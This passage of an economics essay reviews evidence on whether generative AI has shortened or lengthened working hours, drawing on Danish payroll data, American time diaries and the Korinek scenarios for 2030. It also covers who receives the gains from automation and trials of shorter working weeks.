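If chatbot users had gone home 14 minutes earlier each day and their employers had paid them for fewer hours, the change would appear in payroll data. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to monthly administrative records of hours and earnings up to December 2024. They compared users with non-users in the same occupations before and after ChatGPT's launch. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed gap between the two groups, which matters here because users already earned 4% to 9% more than similar non-users before ChatGPT existed.

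Humlum and Vestergaard found no measurable change in hours or earnings two years after the launch, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. Earnings were unaffected even among people who used chatbots every day or reported saving more than an hour a day. Danish employers can hire and fire cheaply, and most workers in these occupations negotiate with their employers every year, so rigid rules are unlikely to explain the whole result.

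A 2% change in hours is about 10 minutes in an eight-hour day. The data therefore rule out that users cut their recorded hours by the full 14 minutes they saved, but not that they cut them by half that amount. Payroll data can also miss changes in effort and unpaid work. A salaried employee's recorded hours may stay the same if they idle for an hour or work an extra hour in the evening.

The limit on earnings also does not rule out an effect. If productivity rose by 3%, in line with the time saved, a 2% pay rise would mean a pass-through of two-thirds (the fraction of a productivity gain that reaches workers as higher pay). The users' own answers imply a much lower pass-through of roughly 2% to 6%. Almost 98% reported no effect of AI on their earnings, and the average perceived gain was 0.19% where employers encouraged chatbots and 0.05% elsewhere.

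Comparing users with non-users would miss any effect that AI had on both groups. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for such an effect by tracking the eleven occupations as a whole, and found that the occupations' share of all hours worked in Denmark stayed at about 20%. About 22% of the people they invited completed the survey. To check whether more willing respondents gave different answers, they randomly varied the reward for taking part, and found no sign of a difference.

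### Longer days in American time diaries

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *AI and the Extended Workday* that working days became longer in the United States. They used the American Time Use Survey, in which respondents account for the previous day in 15-minute steps. These diaries can capture unpaid overtime that payroll data miss.

Jiang and colleagues ranked occupations by how much ChatGPT could help with their tasks, then compared diaries from 2022 and 2023, leaving out the technology industry. Weekly working time rose by 3.75 hours more in occupations at the 75th percentile of the ranking than in those at the 25th, and leisure fell by 3.85 hours more. The difference in working time is almost 11% of the average 35.2-hour week respondents worked. The difference appeared only in occupations where people did not already work very long weeks.

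The ranking measures what AI could do in an occupation, not whether a respondent used it. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) cites Pew Research surveys in which 12% of employed Americans had used ChatGPT for a work task by July 2023, and 20% by February 2024. If the share of users was 20 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupations, and only users worked longer, each of them would have had to add almost 19 hours a week to produce the average difference of 3.75 hours. AI may have lengthened some non-users' days too, for instance by speeding up colleagues who send them work, but this seems unlikely to explain so large an effect.

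Changes to remote work may also have contributed, because most of the jobs that ChatGPT can help with are office jobs, and many employers were still revising their rules on working from home in 2023. Jiang and colleagues have only one year of data before the launch and one after it, so they cannot show whether hours in these jobs were already rising faster than in others. Their weekly estimates are also noisy, because each one is the hours from a single day's diary multiplied by seven.

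The American estimate of 3.75 extra hours a week is more than five times the largest effect consistent with the Danish data, about 40 minutes in a 35-hour week. Unpaid overtime and differences between the two labour markets could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. AI may have lengthened some Americans' working days, but the American estimate is probably too high.

A second estimate by Jiang and colleagues is easier to believe. They used diaries from 2004 to 2023 and measured exposure by comparing job descriptions with the text of AI patents. Within occupations, a 50-percentile rise in exposure was associated with 1.15 more hours of work a week. The patents cover two decades of AI, including handwriting tools and voice recognition, so the estimate is only indirect evidence about chatbots.

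### Why AI might lengthen the working day

Jiang and colleagues explain longer hours with a standard economic model in which a worker receives a fixed sum plus a share of what she produces. A large share motivates her, but it also exposes her pay to bad luck, such as a customer who cancels an order. The employer has to weigh motivation against risk. In a simple version of the model, the best share *b* and her effort *e* are

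*b* = *k*² / (*k*² + *n*)

*e* is proportional to *b* × *k*

where *k* is what she produces with each unit of effort. The number *n* is larger when luck affects her output more, when she dislikes risk more or when effort tires her more.

Suppose *k* and *n* are both 1, so she receives half of any extra output. If AI raises *k* to 1.2, the best share rises to 59% and her effort rises by 42%. If AI leaves her productivity unchanged but helps her employer tell effort from luck, *n* might fall to 0.5. The best share then rises to two-thirds and her effort by a third. These numbers are only illustrative, but in this model higher productivity and closer monitoring can each lead to longer hours.

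This simple version leaves out the income effect, which Jiang and colleagues add to show why bargaining power matters. Workers who can claim much of the gain become richer and want more free time, which offsets some of the pressure to work longer. If the gain goes to employers or customers instead, the income effect doesn't offset that pressure.

Jiang and colleagues have some evidence for all three mechanisms. On productivity, they found that people in occupations at the 75th percentile for tasks that AI complements worked 2.8 hours a week more than people in occupations at the 25th, and had higher hourly pay. The researchers compare this to the economist William Stanley Jevons's 1865 argument that more efficient engines would increase the demand for coal. When an hour of work produces more, employers may want more hours of it.

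The sudden move to remote work in 2020, before ChatGPT, provides a test of whether monitoring increases working time. Among 65 occupations that people could do from home, weekly working time rose by 2.2 hours more in those at the 75th percentile of exposure to surveillance software than in those at the 25th. Self-employed people also worked from home but have no employer to watch them, and the software had no measurable effect on their hours. This makes monitoring a more convincing explanation than remote work alone.

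Bargaining power also appears to matter. The increase in weekly hours associated with AI was 2.9 hours smaller where employers had many vacancies relative to the number of jobs, and so had to compete for staff. When bargaining power was measured by whether a few large firms dominated local hiring, the difference was only 0.75 hours, and the evidence for it was weaker. In staff reviews on Glassdoor, people in occupations more exposed to AI were slightly less satisfied with their jobs and complained more about surveillance.

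#### Taking on more work unasked

Workers may also work longer days even when they aren't supervised more closely or rewarded more. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months in 2025 studying an American technology company with 200 employees. Ye observed people at work and held more than 40 interviews. The company offered everyone AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them, according to ITPro's *AI isn't making work easier, it's intensifying it*.

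In an interview with Laura Counts, Ye described employees who took on work that others would previously have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, using time that had been a break from work. They also kept several tasks going at once. Many found this exciting at the time, but later said they felt busier and less able to switch off.

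Ye also described how voluntary extra effort can become compulsory as managers and colleagues get used to employees producing more. In an October 2026 poll of 1,068 Americans in computer-based jobs, 46% of AI users said they were expected to handle more work after they started using AI, according to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026). Only 26% put saved time into extra work. Hubstaff, which commissioned the poll, sells time-tracking software and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

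The Berkeley study explains how work can expand, but not how common this is. It covers one company in an industry where people have unusual freedom to invent new tasks, and has no comparison group without AI.

### Time saved at home

AI can also save time on unpaid tasks. Blank and colleagues studied browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. They sorted websites into leisure sites, such as Instagram, and productive ones, such as search engines, job boards and educational sites.

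People often start using ChatGPT because something in their lives has changed. Someone who loses her job might use it to write applications, but she would spend more time on job sites even without it. To separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of such changes, Blank and colleagues calculated how much of each household's browsing in 2021 a chatbot could have replaced. Households with higher scores were more likely to take up ChatGPT later. The score is what economists call an instrument. If it affects later browsing only by making people more likely to use ChatGPT, researchers can find the effect of using it by comparing households with high and low scores.

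By this method, adopting ChatGPT raised the leisure share of browsing by about 30 percentage points and left time on productive sites unchanged. Blank and colleagues infer that households got more done in the same productive time, and their model implies that AI made productive online tasks 76% to 176% more efficient. UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Use of AI Yields Bigger Productivity Gains Than Seen by Business* gives the example of fixing a leaking tap. Learning how used to take 20 to 30 minutes of forums and videos, but a chatbot can explain it in under two minutes.

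AI plausibly speeds up online errands, but the estimated effect on leisure is too large to be credible. It implies that adopters spent about four and a half times as long on leisure sites. A one-unit rise in the score (on a logarithmic scale) raised leisure browsing by 2.9% and the chance of ever using ChatGPT by 1.9 percentage points. The method attributes the whole increase in leisure browsing to those few extra users. If high-scoring households increased their leisure browsing even slightly for another reason, the calculation would magnify the error about fifty times.

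The results also do not show directly that AI freed any time. If time on productive sites stayed the same, the extra leisure browsing must have replaced something else. Total browsing on home computers rose, so people may have watched less television, used their phones less or slept less, none of which the data cover. In an earlier draft, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2025) reported that productive activities fell, which would have fitted better with AI freeing time. The study also leaves out cooking, cleaning and looking after children, which take up much of people's unpaid working time.

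### Fixed and expandable workloads

The four main studies conflict less than they first appear to, because the researchers measured different quantities.

| What the researchers measured | Study | Data up to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active work during paid hours | Suh and Oh | June 2025 | 3.8% less among users |
| Hours in administrative records | Humlum and Vestergaard | December 2024 | No change larger than 2% |
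| Working time in diaries | Jiang and colleagues | 2023 | 3.75 hours a week more in highly exposed jobs |
| Leisure browsing on home computers | Blank and colleagues | December 2024 | Large increase |

Active working time equals the number of tasks multiplied by the time each one takes. If AI cuts the time per task by 3.8% and the number of tasks stays the same, active work falls by 3.8%. If the number of tasks grows by 4%, the extra work uses up the whole saving. For working time to rise by 11%, as in the American diaries, the number of tasks would have to grow by 15%.

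A payroll clerk and a programmer might both have 40-hour contracts. The clerk has 500 people to pay each month however fast she works, so AI gives her some slack, as in the Korean survey. The programmer always has more features she could build, so AI lets her build more of them, and she may stay late to finish one, as in the Berkeley study. Payroll data would show 40 hours for both. A diary would probably show more than 40 hours for the programmer and 40 for the clerk, even if she spent some of them idle at her desk.

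Workloads also become less fixed over time. The clerk's employer may notice the slack and give her another 100 people to pay, or decide not to replace a colleague who leaves. Suh and Oh describe the slack as latent productivity, which employers could turn into output by changing incentives and redesigning jobs. The clerk could therefore lose her free minutes unless she and her employer agree to shorten her day. Trials of a four-day week attempt this on a larger scale.

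### The first evidence on AI agents

Most of these data predate the widespread use of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves once a person has set a goal. An agent that works alone for an hour could give its user an hour off, but the user could also start a second agent. At the company in the Berkeley study, some employees ran several at once. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on the researchers' article in *Harvard Business Review*, recognised the pattern in his own work and called the productivity boost "exhausting" (Willison 2026).

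*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows software developers at a company with a "2x mandate", presumably a demand to double output. After developers adopted AI, their active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of their activity far outside their usual hours rose from 7% to 11%. They submitted about 36% more code changes, or 15% more after adjusting for trends that affected everyone in the same month. Recorded activity exaggerates any increase in hours, because each additional change adds a timestamp. Still, developers showed no sign of using AI to work less, and the pattern was the same for activities that agents did not carry out themselves.

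Agents also seem to widen the range of work people attempt. In a company survey analysed in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), engineers who used coding agents for more kinds of work were more likely to report that the agents had made new work possible. They also named more colleagues who would otherwise have been involved in the work. Only about 16% of employees answered the survey, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

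The monitoring company ActivTrak analysed the activity of 9,140 knowledge workers and found that AI users' workdays were up to 90 minutes longer, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026). ActivTrak measured the span of the workday, which can include long breaks. Busy people may also be more likely to start using AI.

Generative AI now saves some workers a substantial amount of time. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. More than half of workers did not use AI regularly. A third reported that it saved them at least an hour a week, including 9% who saved eight hours or more. These answers imply an average saving of at least 58 minutes a week across all workers, compared with roughly 34 minutes in Korea a year earlier, though the two surveys asked different questions.

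The 9% account for more than half of all hours saved. If their estimates are right, each saves a full working day every week, enough for a four-day week with no loss of output. But time savings rise steeply with education, income and seniority, and high earners already tend to work long hours. The workers who could most easily take the extra day off may therefore be among the least likely to do so.

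## Who receives the gains from automation

A worker who saves time with AI can afford a shorter week only if she earns as much in fewer hours, or if the things she buys become cheaper. The gain from automation can go to her, to her employer's shareholders, or to customers.

Suppose a firm charges $400 to prepare a small company's annual accounts. A bookkeeper spends ten hours on them at $30 an hour, and the other $100 covers rent, software and profit. AI then cuts the work to five hours, which saves $150. If the bookkeeper's pay doubles to $60 an hour, she earns the same $300 in half the time. If her hourly pay and the price stay the same, the owner makes $150 more. If the firm instead cuts the price to $250, a client who earns $30 an hour could work five hours less and still buy as much as before.

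AI saves five hours of work in all three cases, but the bookkeeper can take them as free time only in the first. In the other two, she earns $150 per set of accounts and has to find twice as many clients to keep her income the same.

### What decides the split

If every bookkeeping firm can buy the same AI, the firms will undercut one another until the price is close to $250. If only one firm has it, that firm can charge $399 and keep almost the whole gain. The AI supplier may also take a share. If it has no serious rivals, it could charge nearly $150 for each set of accounts, leaving the bookkeeping firm and its clients hardly better off than before.

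In a November 2026 speech, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that competition among AI companies could make the technology "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity" that helps small businesses grow, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). If a handful of companies win instead, he said, most of the gains could go to their owners. The news agency IANS reported in *US* (2026) that Barr also cited workers' bargaining power and whether AI replaces people or makes them more productive as factors.

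A bookkeeper has bargaining power if she can easily find another job and her employer cannot easily find another bookkeeper. So far, AI users do not seem to have gained much from bargaining. Their answers in the Danish survey described earlier implied that very little of the productivity gain had reached their pay.

A bookkeeper's pay also depends on how much of the job AI can do. If AI could prepare the accounts alone for $50, no firm would pay her more than about $50 to do it. If clients still need her for half the work, cheaper accounts may attract more clients, and firms may have to compete for bookkeepers.

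### The task model

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the standard framework for this problem. It treats production as a list of tasks, each done by people or machines, whichever is cheaper. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this framework to study AI. Automation affects workers in three ways.

Displacement is the transfer of tasks from workers to machines. If a supermarket replaces a cashier who costs $20 an hour with a self-checkout machine that costs $19, labour loses the full $20, although the supermarket saves only $1.

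The productivity effect works in the other direction. Lower costs make people richer, so they buy more, and this raises demand for the tasks that people still do. The effect is larger when automation saves more money. Replacing $20 of wages with a machine that costs $19 creates $1 of new spending power, while a $2 machine creates $18. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the $19 kind "so-so" automation because it displaces as many workers as the $2 machine but makes people only slightly richer.

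Reinstatement is the creation of new tasks for people. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to the paper by Korinek and colleagues, gives the example of a nurse who starts checking how well an AI system ranks incoming patients by urgency. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the United States created new tasks about as fast as it automated old ones between 1947 and 1987, but at only about half the rate of automation between 1987 and 2017.

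#### Why wages can lag behind productivity

Machines also have to come from somewhere. If companies want many more data centres than builders can supply, whoever owns the existing ones can charge more for them. Korinek and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the average wage:

wage change ≈ *p* − ⅔ × *r*

Here *p* is the share of work done with AI multiplied by the average cost saving on that work, and *r* is the percentage rise in the rental price of capital. The fraction is capital's 40% share of income divided by labour's 60%.

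Suppose AI assists with or takes over 12% of all work, and the cost of each of these tasks falls by 45% (in logarithmic terms). Then *p* is 5.4%. If the rental price of capital stayed the same, wages would rise by the full 5.4%. If it rose by 4.6%, wages would rise by only about 2.3%, and owners of capital would receive the rest.

In the long run, companies can always build more machines, so *r* falls back to zero and workers receive the full *p*. The labour share can still be lower than before, because owners earn an ordinary return on a much larger stock of machines. Wages can therefore rise while the labour share falls. For leisure, it matters whether output grows faster than the labour share falls.

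### The American labour share

Workers in American businesses outside farming received 52.7% of those businesses' output as pay and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This is the lowest share since the series began in 1947, just below the 52.8% first reported for the previous quarter.

Another official measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income, fell to 49.6% in the same quarter, and 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which it was below half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that corporate profits reached a record share of income.

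The labour share of business output was about 63% for much of the late twentieth century. If it had stayed there and productivity had grown as it did, hourly pay would now be almost 20% higher. A full-time worker could then earn her present pay in about 33.5 hours a week instead of 40.

Recent gains have also favoured owners. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.4% while hourly pay rose by only 0.7% after inflation, about 30% as much. A worker with a 40-hour week could use that pay rise to work 17 minutes less each week without losing income, compared with 56 minutes if her pay had risen as fast as output per hour. Employers' profits do not account for the whole shortfall, because expensive oil also pushed up consumer prices during the year.

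#### How much of the fall is due to AI

Most of the fall in labor's share of income happened before generative AI existed. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York date the long decline to the early 2000s, with an especially sharp drop around the 2008 financial crisis (*The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share*, Liberty Street Economics, 2026). By June 2026 the share was 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level. Even if AI had caused that whole decline and everything since, it would explain only about three of the ten points lost since the late twentieth century.

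The New York Fed economists also found that almost all of the decline in workers' share of income since 2019 took place within industries, as it did after the previous two recessions. Little of it came from the economy shifting towards industries that pay out less of their income in wages. They list several possible causes of the long decline, including new technology, higher profit margins and the growth of very large "superstar" firms, but do not try to separate their effects.

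Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, also thinks that most of the productivity gains behind the falling labour share predate the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and restraint in hiring after companies overhired following the pandemic, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*. But he believes that AI has made business more concentrated, and that the labour share could fall below 50%.

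AI may have started to raise productivity through investment. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, says American companies increased their software investment by 11.1% a year between 2019 and 2024. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that does not come from extra labour and equipment, slowed from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025. Hiring Lab concludes that AI has so far raised output per hour because companies are buying more of it, not because it has made them more efficient. Owners expect a return on that spending, so this growth leaves less for wages than one would expect from the productivity figures.

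### Scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues published their scenarios in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the Claude AI models. They divide American workers into two groups: knowledge workers, who work in management, the professions, sales and offices and hold 62% of jobs, and everyone else. Their model leaves out advances in robotics, so AI directly affects only knowledge work. Displaced knowledge workers have to look for other jobs, often in occupations they were not trained for.

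The three scenarios start from the same conditions in mid-2026 but differ in how quickly AI improves and spreads and how disruptive it is. The changes in output and wages below are relative to an economy without AI, which would grow by 2% a year and have 3.8% unemployment.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
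| Part of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Output | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage of knowledge workers | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage of other workers | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment of knowledge workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

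The first few rows largely determine the labour share. In the substantial scenario, AI automates 9% of all work (three-quarters of 12%). New tasks replace a quarter of that, so workers lose a net 6.75% of their tasks, which alone would lower the labour share from 60% to 56%. Two smaller effects nearly cancel each other out. People spend a larger part of their income on tasks that machines have not made cheaper, which raises the labour share, but machines also become more expensive to rent, which lowers it.

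Other workers gain because of the same bottleneck. For example, if AI speeds up the design and approval of buildings, construction companies want more electricians, and knowledge workers cannot retrain quickly enough to fill the vacancies.

Korinek and colleagues do not say how likely each scenario is. They surveyed 10,980 American adults about the future of AI and entered the responses into the model. The typical respondent's expectations gave results close to those of the substantial scenario.

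### How much free time wages could buy

Total labour income equals output multiplied by the labour share. Korinek and colleagues start from a share of 60%, which they call the conventional value for the United States. The official figure is lower, at 52.7%, but the calculation depends only on the proportion by which the share falls.

modest: 1.016 × 59.4 / 60 = 1.006

substantial: 1.083 × 56.1 / 60 = 1.013

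extreme: 1.324 × 45.2 / 60 = 0.997

In the extreme scenario, the country produces almost a third more, but workers as a group earn 0.3% less than they would have without AI. Korinek and colleagues, who add up the wages directly, report gains of 0.6%, 1.4% and 0.5%, so labour income hardly changes by either method.

Workers' wages would therefore fund very little extra leisure. If workers shared the reported gains equally and took all of them as free time, a 40-hour week would shrink by 14 minutes in the modest scenario, 33 minutes in the substantial one and only 12 minutes in the extreme one, even though the extreme scenario has by far the most output.

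The averages hide large differences between occupations. The next table shows how many hours a week someone would have to work in 2030 with AI to earn what they would have earned in 40 hours without it.

| Weekly hours for the same income | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge worker with a job | 39.8 | 40.1 | 45.2 |
| Other worker with a job | 39.6 | 37.8 | 29.9 |

In the extreme scenario, an electrician could afford a 30-hour week while an accountant would have to work 45 hours. The electrician would probably cut her hours less than that, to just under 38 a week if she divided her gain between money and time as people have done since 1870. If many electricians worked less, their labour would become scarcer still and output would fall. The table excludes these effects because the model holds the supply of labour fixed.

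In the extreme scenario, people would have more time away from paid work, but mostly as unemployment. The share of the labour force with a job would fall from 96.2% to 88.1%. If the same reduction in total work were spread over everyone, a 40-hour week would shorten to about 36 hours and 40 minutes.

#### What the result depends on

The near-zero change in labour income depends on how quickly companies can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in its rental price. They also ran the extreme scenario with other values, and multiplying output by the labour share gives these changes in labour income:

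| Growth in capital per 1% rise in its price | Output | Labour share | Labour income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21.3% | 41.2% | −17% |
| 3% | +32.4% | 45.2% | 0% |
| 6% | +37.2% | 46.9% | +7% |
| Unlimited | +43.3% | 49.1% | +17% |

If companies could build data centres and chips without any rise in cost, workers as a group could work 34 hours a week for the same income. If capital were very scarce, they would have to work 48. Korinek and colleagues assumed that the supply of capital expands fairly easily with demand, because investors worldwide finance computing equipment and companies can build it within a year or two. How easily it expands is uncertain, and the effect on labour income could plausibly be well above or below zero.

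Workers can also lose income without a dramatic leap in AI. Korinek and colleagues combined the AI capabilities of the substantial scenario with 90% automation, no new tasks and scarce capital. In this economy-wide case of so-so automation, output rose by 7.2%, but labour income fell by an amount equal to 4.3% of output, or about 7% of what workers would otherwise have earned.

Wage rules and customs determine whether workers face lower pay or fewer jobs. If knowledge workers' pay adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, it would be 42% lower, but only 2.6% of them would be unemployed. If it adjusted very slowly, their pay would be 2.8% higher, but 24% would have no job.

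Some economists who reviewed the model questioned whether occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understates effects already visible in the data. The model also treats everyone in each occupational group as earning the same wage, so it cannot track an individual accountant who loses her job and starts again at lower pay.

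### Who owns the capital

In the extreme scenario, income from capital is 81% higher than without AI. For every $100 the economy would have produced without AI, owners of capital receive about $73 instead of $40, and workers still receive about $60. The effect on leisure then depends on how many people own capital.

Most Americans own little stock. The Federal Reserve estimates that in recent years the richest tenth of households have held nearly 90% of all household-owned shares, and the poorer half about 1%. If the extra $33 went to households in proportion to those holdings, the richest tenth would receive about $29 and the poorer half about 33 cents.

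Capital also includes houses and small businesses, which are more widely owned than shares. But owners gain from AI through their houses only if rents or house prices rise, which makes life more expensive for tenants. Many employees own shares through retirement accounts, so they might use their gains to retire earlier rather than shorten their working week. Ordinary savers also find it harder to buy shares in private AI companies than shares on the stock market.

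Rich owners are too few to change average hours much, so capital income could bring leisure to most people only if ownership became much broader or governments transferred some of it through taxes and dividends. Korinek and colleagues calculate that, in the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of output would fully compensate knowledge workers and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20% better off.

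### Jobs lost to AI so far

By late 2026, few workers appear to have lost jobs to AI. In the November speech, Barr said that there had been "relatively little displacement", and that AI had increased demand for labour in some sectors. Korinek and colleagues describe the effects in national data as fairly small. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, American businesses increased output by 2.6% while total hours worked rose by only 0.2%, which suggests slow hiring rather than mass layoffs. According to Hiring Lab, the average private-sector week has not shortened either, staying at about 34 hours for three years.

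These figures do not rule out large losses later. The three scenarios barely differ before the end of 2027, so the 2026 data would look much the same in each.

#### Entry-level work

The clearest signs of displacement concern young people. Barr noted that AI may already be replacing labour in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from the American payroll company ADP. They found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, with no such decline among older workers in the same occupations.

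They compared jobs within the same companies, so a general slump at a company cannot explain the difference. Other changes that affected the same jobs could still explain part of it. Software companies, for instance, hired many junior programmers during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. Humlum and Vestergaard found no measurable effect on earnings or hours in Danish data, which is a reason for caution. But they compared people who already had jobs, so they could learn little about applicants whom nobody hired.

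Even a mild decline in demand for labour would hurt young people first. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, about 0.63% of knowledge workers leave their jobs each month in normal times, or more than 7% a year. Employment in knowledge work falls by only 3.9% between mid-2026 and 2030 in the substantial scenario. Employers could make that reduction without dismissing anyone, by not replacing some of the people who leave. This would mainly hurt people looking for their first job, and the harm would not appear in layoff statistics.

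#### What employers say about layoffs

Announcements that blame AI for job cuts are weak evidence that AI caused them. A chief executive who hired too many people in 2022 may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company efficient. Daco's account of the productivity figures, in which companies are still correcting their post-pandemic hiring, makes overhiring a plausible explanation for at least some of the cuts.

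AI can also lead to layoffs without automating any work. A company that spends heavily on data centres may cut its payroll to pay for them, and its executives could truthfully cite AI as the reason.

Companies can also understate AI's role in job cuts. According to Reuters, a backlash against the rapid AI build-out influenced the American midterm elections in November 2026, which gives companies a reason to keep quiet about replacing people with AI. Counts of announced job cuts also leave out the vacancies that companies never advertise and the jobs that AI creates elsewhere. Comparing employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI within the same company is more informative than asking the company why it cut jobs.

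### The case that the gains will spread

Optimists can point out that workers have gained a great deal from earlier technologies even though the labour share has fallen, because over long periods growth has mattered far more to them than their share of output. American output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since 1947 and is now more than five times as high. The labour share fell from about 65% in the early 1950s to 52.7%, but an hour's pay still buys about four and a half times as much of what businesses produce.

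The productivity gains of the 1990s also spread after a delay. According to Roytburg, a few technology companies made most of the early investments and took most of the early profits. Cheaper software then raised productivity across the economy, and wages rose afterward. Barr's hope that AI will become a cheap commodity relies on a similar process. Competition would lower the price of AI, and the companies using it would then compete to lower the prices of everything else.

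Korinek and colleagues already include falling prices in their calculation for the extreme scenario, so falling prices alone do not overturn it. They assume perfect competition, so every cost saving reaches customers, and they measure wages by what workers can buy. If AI companies had enough market power to keep prices high, workers would do worse than in the model. Some important prices, such as rents, may not fall at all.

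The model covers only goods and services included in GDP, so it leaves out the time consumers save by using AI at home. That time can become leisure without any rise in pay.

New tasks are a more promising source of gains for workers, and the scenarios differ most in their assumptions about them. In the postwar decades, people moved into new kinds of work about as fast as machines took over old ones. If that happened again, AI would lower the labour share very little. The extreme scenario assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people.

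History is not enough to determine which assumption is better. Earlier machines could usually do only the task they were built for, so people had time to learn new tasks. A general-purpose AI system may be able to do many new cognitive tasks as soon as they appear. People might keep the tasks that require physical skill, legal responsibility or a human presence, but nobody knows how many such tasks will exist.

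Optimists also argue from the theory itself that once companies have built all the machines they want, wages rise by the full productivity gain, even if the labour share stays lower. Korinek and colleagues accept this for the long run. But their assumptions about the supply of capital come from a model in which the adjustment takes decades, so an office worker who loses her job in 2029 could reach retirement age before it is complete.

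## How shorter working weeks are agreed, and what trials of them found

Workers whose hourly pay has risen can afford a shorter week, but they usually cannot choose one individually, because employers set the hours for most jobs. Shorter weeks have come mainly from union contracts, company policies and laws, which change many people's hours at once.

### Why employees rarely choose their own hours

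Some of the costs of employing a person stay the same however many hours she works. Suppose an accountant earns her firm $60 for every hour she spends on clients. Meetings and handovers take four hours a week regardless of her hours, and her health insurance, software and desk cost the firm $240 a week. In a 40-hour week she brings in $2,160, so the firm can pay her at most $1,920, or $48 an hour. In a 32-hour week she brings in $1,680, so it can pay her at most $1,440, or $45 an hour. She would work 20% less but lose 25% of her pay.

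Losing benefits can make a cut in hours much more costly for workers. Under the Affordable Care Act, American employers with at least 50 full-time staff face penalties if they do not offer health insurance to people who average 30 hours a week or more. An employee who goes from 32 hours to 28 may lose her insurance as well as four hours' pay.

Lachowska, Mas and colleagues (2024), in *Work Hours Mismatch*, use a model that shows why workers can be stuck with the wrong hours even when employers compete for them. Suppose someone who works *h* hours a week produces goods worth *T* × *h*ᵃ, where *T* and *a* are fixed numbers. If competition forces the employer to pay out everything she produces, her hourly wage is the average value of her hours. But her last hour adds *a* times that average. The best deal the two can strike sets her hours so that

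value she puts on an hour of free time = *a* × hourly wage

If *a* is above 1, as it can be when people need time each week to get going, she would like to work less at her current wage, but her employer would pay less per hour for a shorter week. If *a* is below 1, perhaps because she tires, she would like to work more, but her employer will not pay the same wage for the extra hours.

Long hours can also signal commitment. Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, studied two large law firms. Partners in such firms share the income, so they want new partners who will work very hard. They cannot observe that trait directly, so they look at how many hours junior lawyers bill to clients.

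Suppose some associates at a firm are content to work 50 hours a week and others 40. If 50 hours were enough for promotion, the second group would work those hours for a few years and slow down once they became partners. The firm therefore expects 65 hours, which only the first group will tolerate. That group then works 15 hours a week more than they would like, and an associate who asks for a 50-hour week looks to the firm like someone who would prefer 40.

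Landers and colleagues concluded from their data that law firm associates work too many hours. In a recent survey, more than half of "Gen-Z" associates said they would give up some salary to bill fewer hours, according to Bloomberg Law's *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours*. AI could help such an associate draft a contract in half the time, but as long as her firm judges her by her hours, she has a reason to fill the time saved with more work. This problem is probably much smaller in jobs without a steep promotion ladder.

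### How many hours people want

Since 1985, a large German household survey has asked people how many hours they would choose to work, taking into account that their income would change too. *Should Friday be the New Saturday?* (Jarosch, Pilossoph and Swaminathan, 2025) analysed the answers of full-time employees. In 2019 these employees worked 42.7 hours a week on average and wanted to work 37.5. More than two-thirds wanted fewer hours, even if they earned less, and fewer than one in ten wanted more. The gap between actual and desired hours was more than eight hours for people who took home about €5,000 a month, and three to four for those who took home €1,000.

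Jarosch and colleagues then estimated how much a legal limit on weekly hours would be worth to these workers. A 37-hour limit would bring the largest benefit, equal to 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP in the revised version of the paper. Even a 32-hour limit would be slightly better than the current 48-hour limit. Well-paid people, who work the longest hours, would benefit disproportionately.

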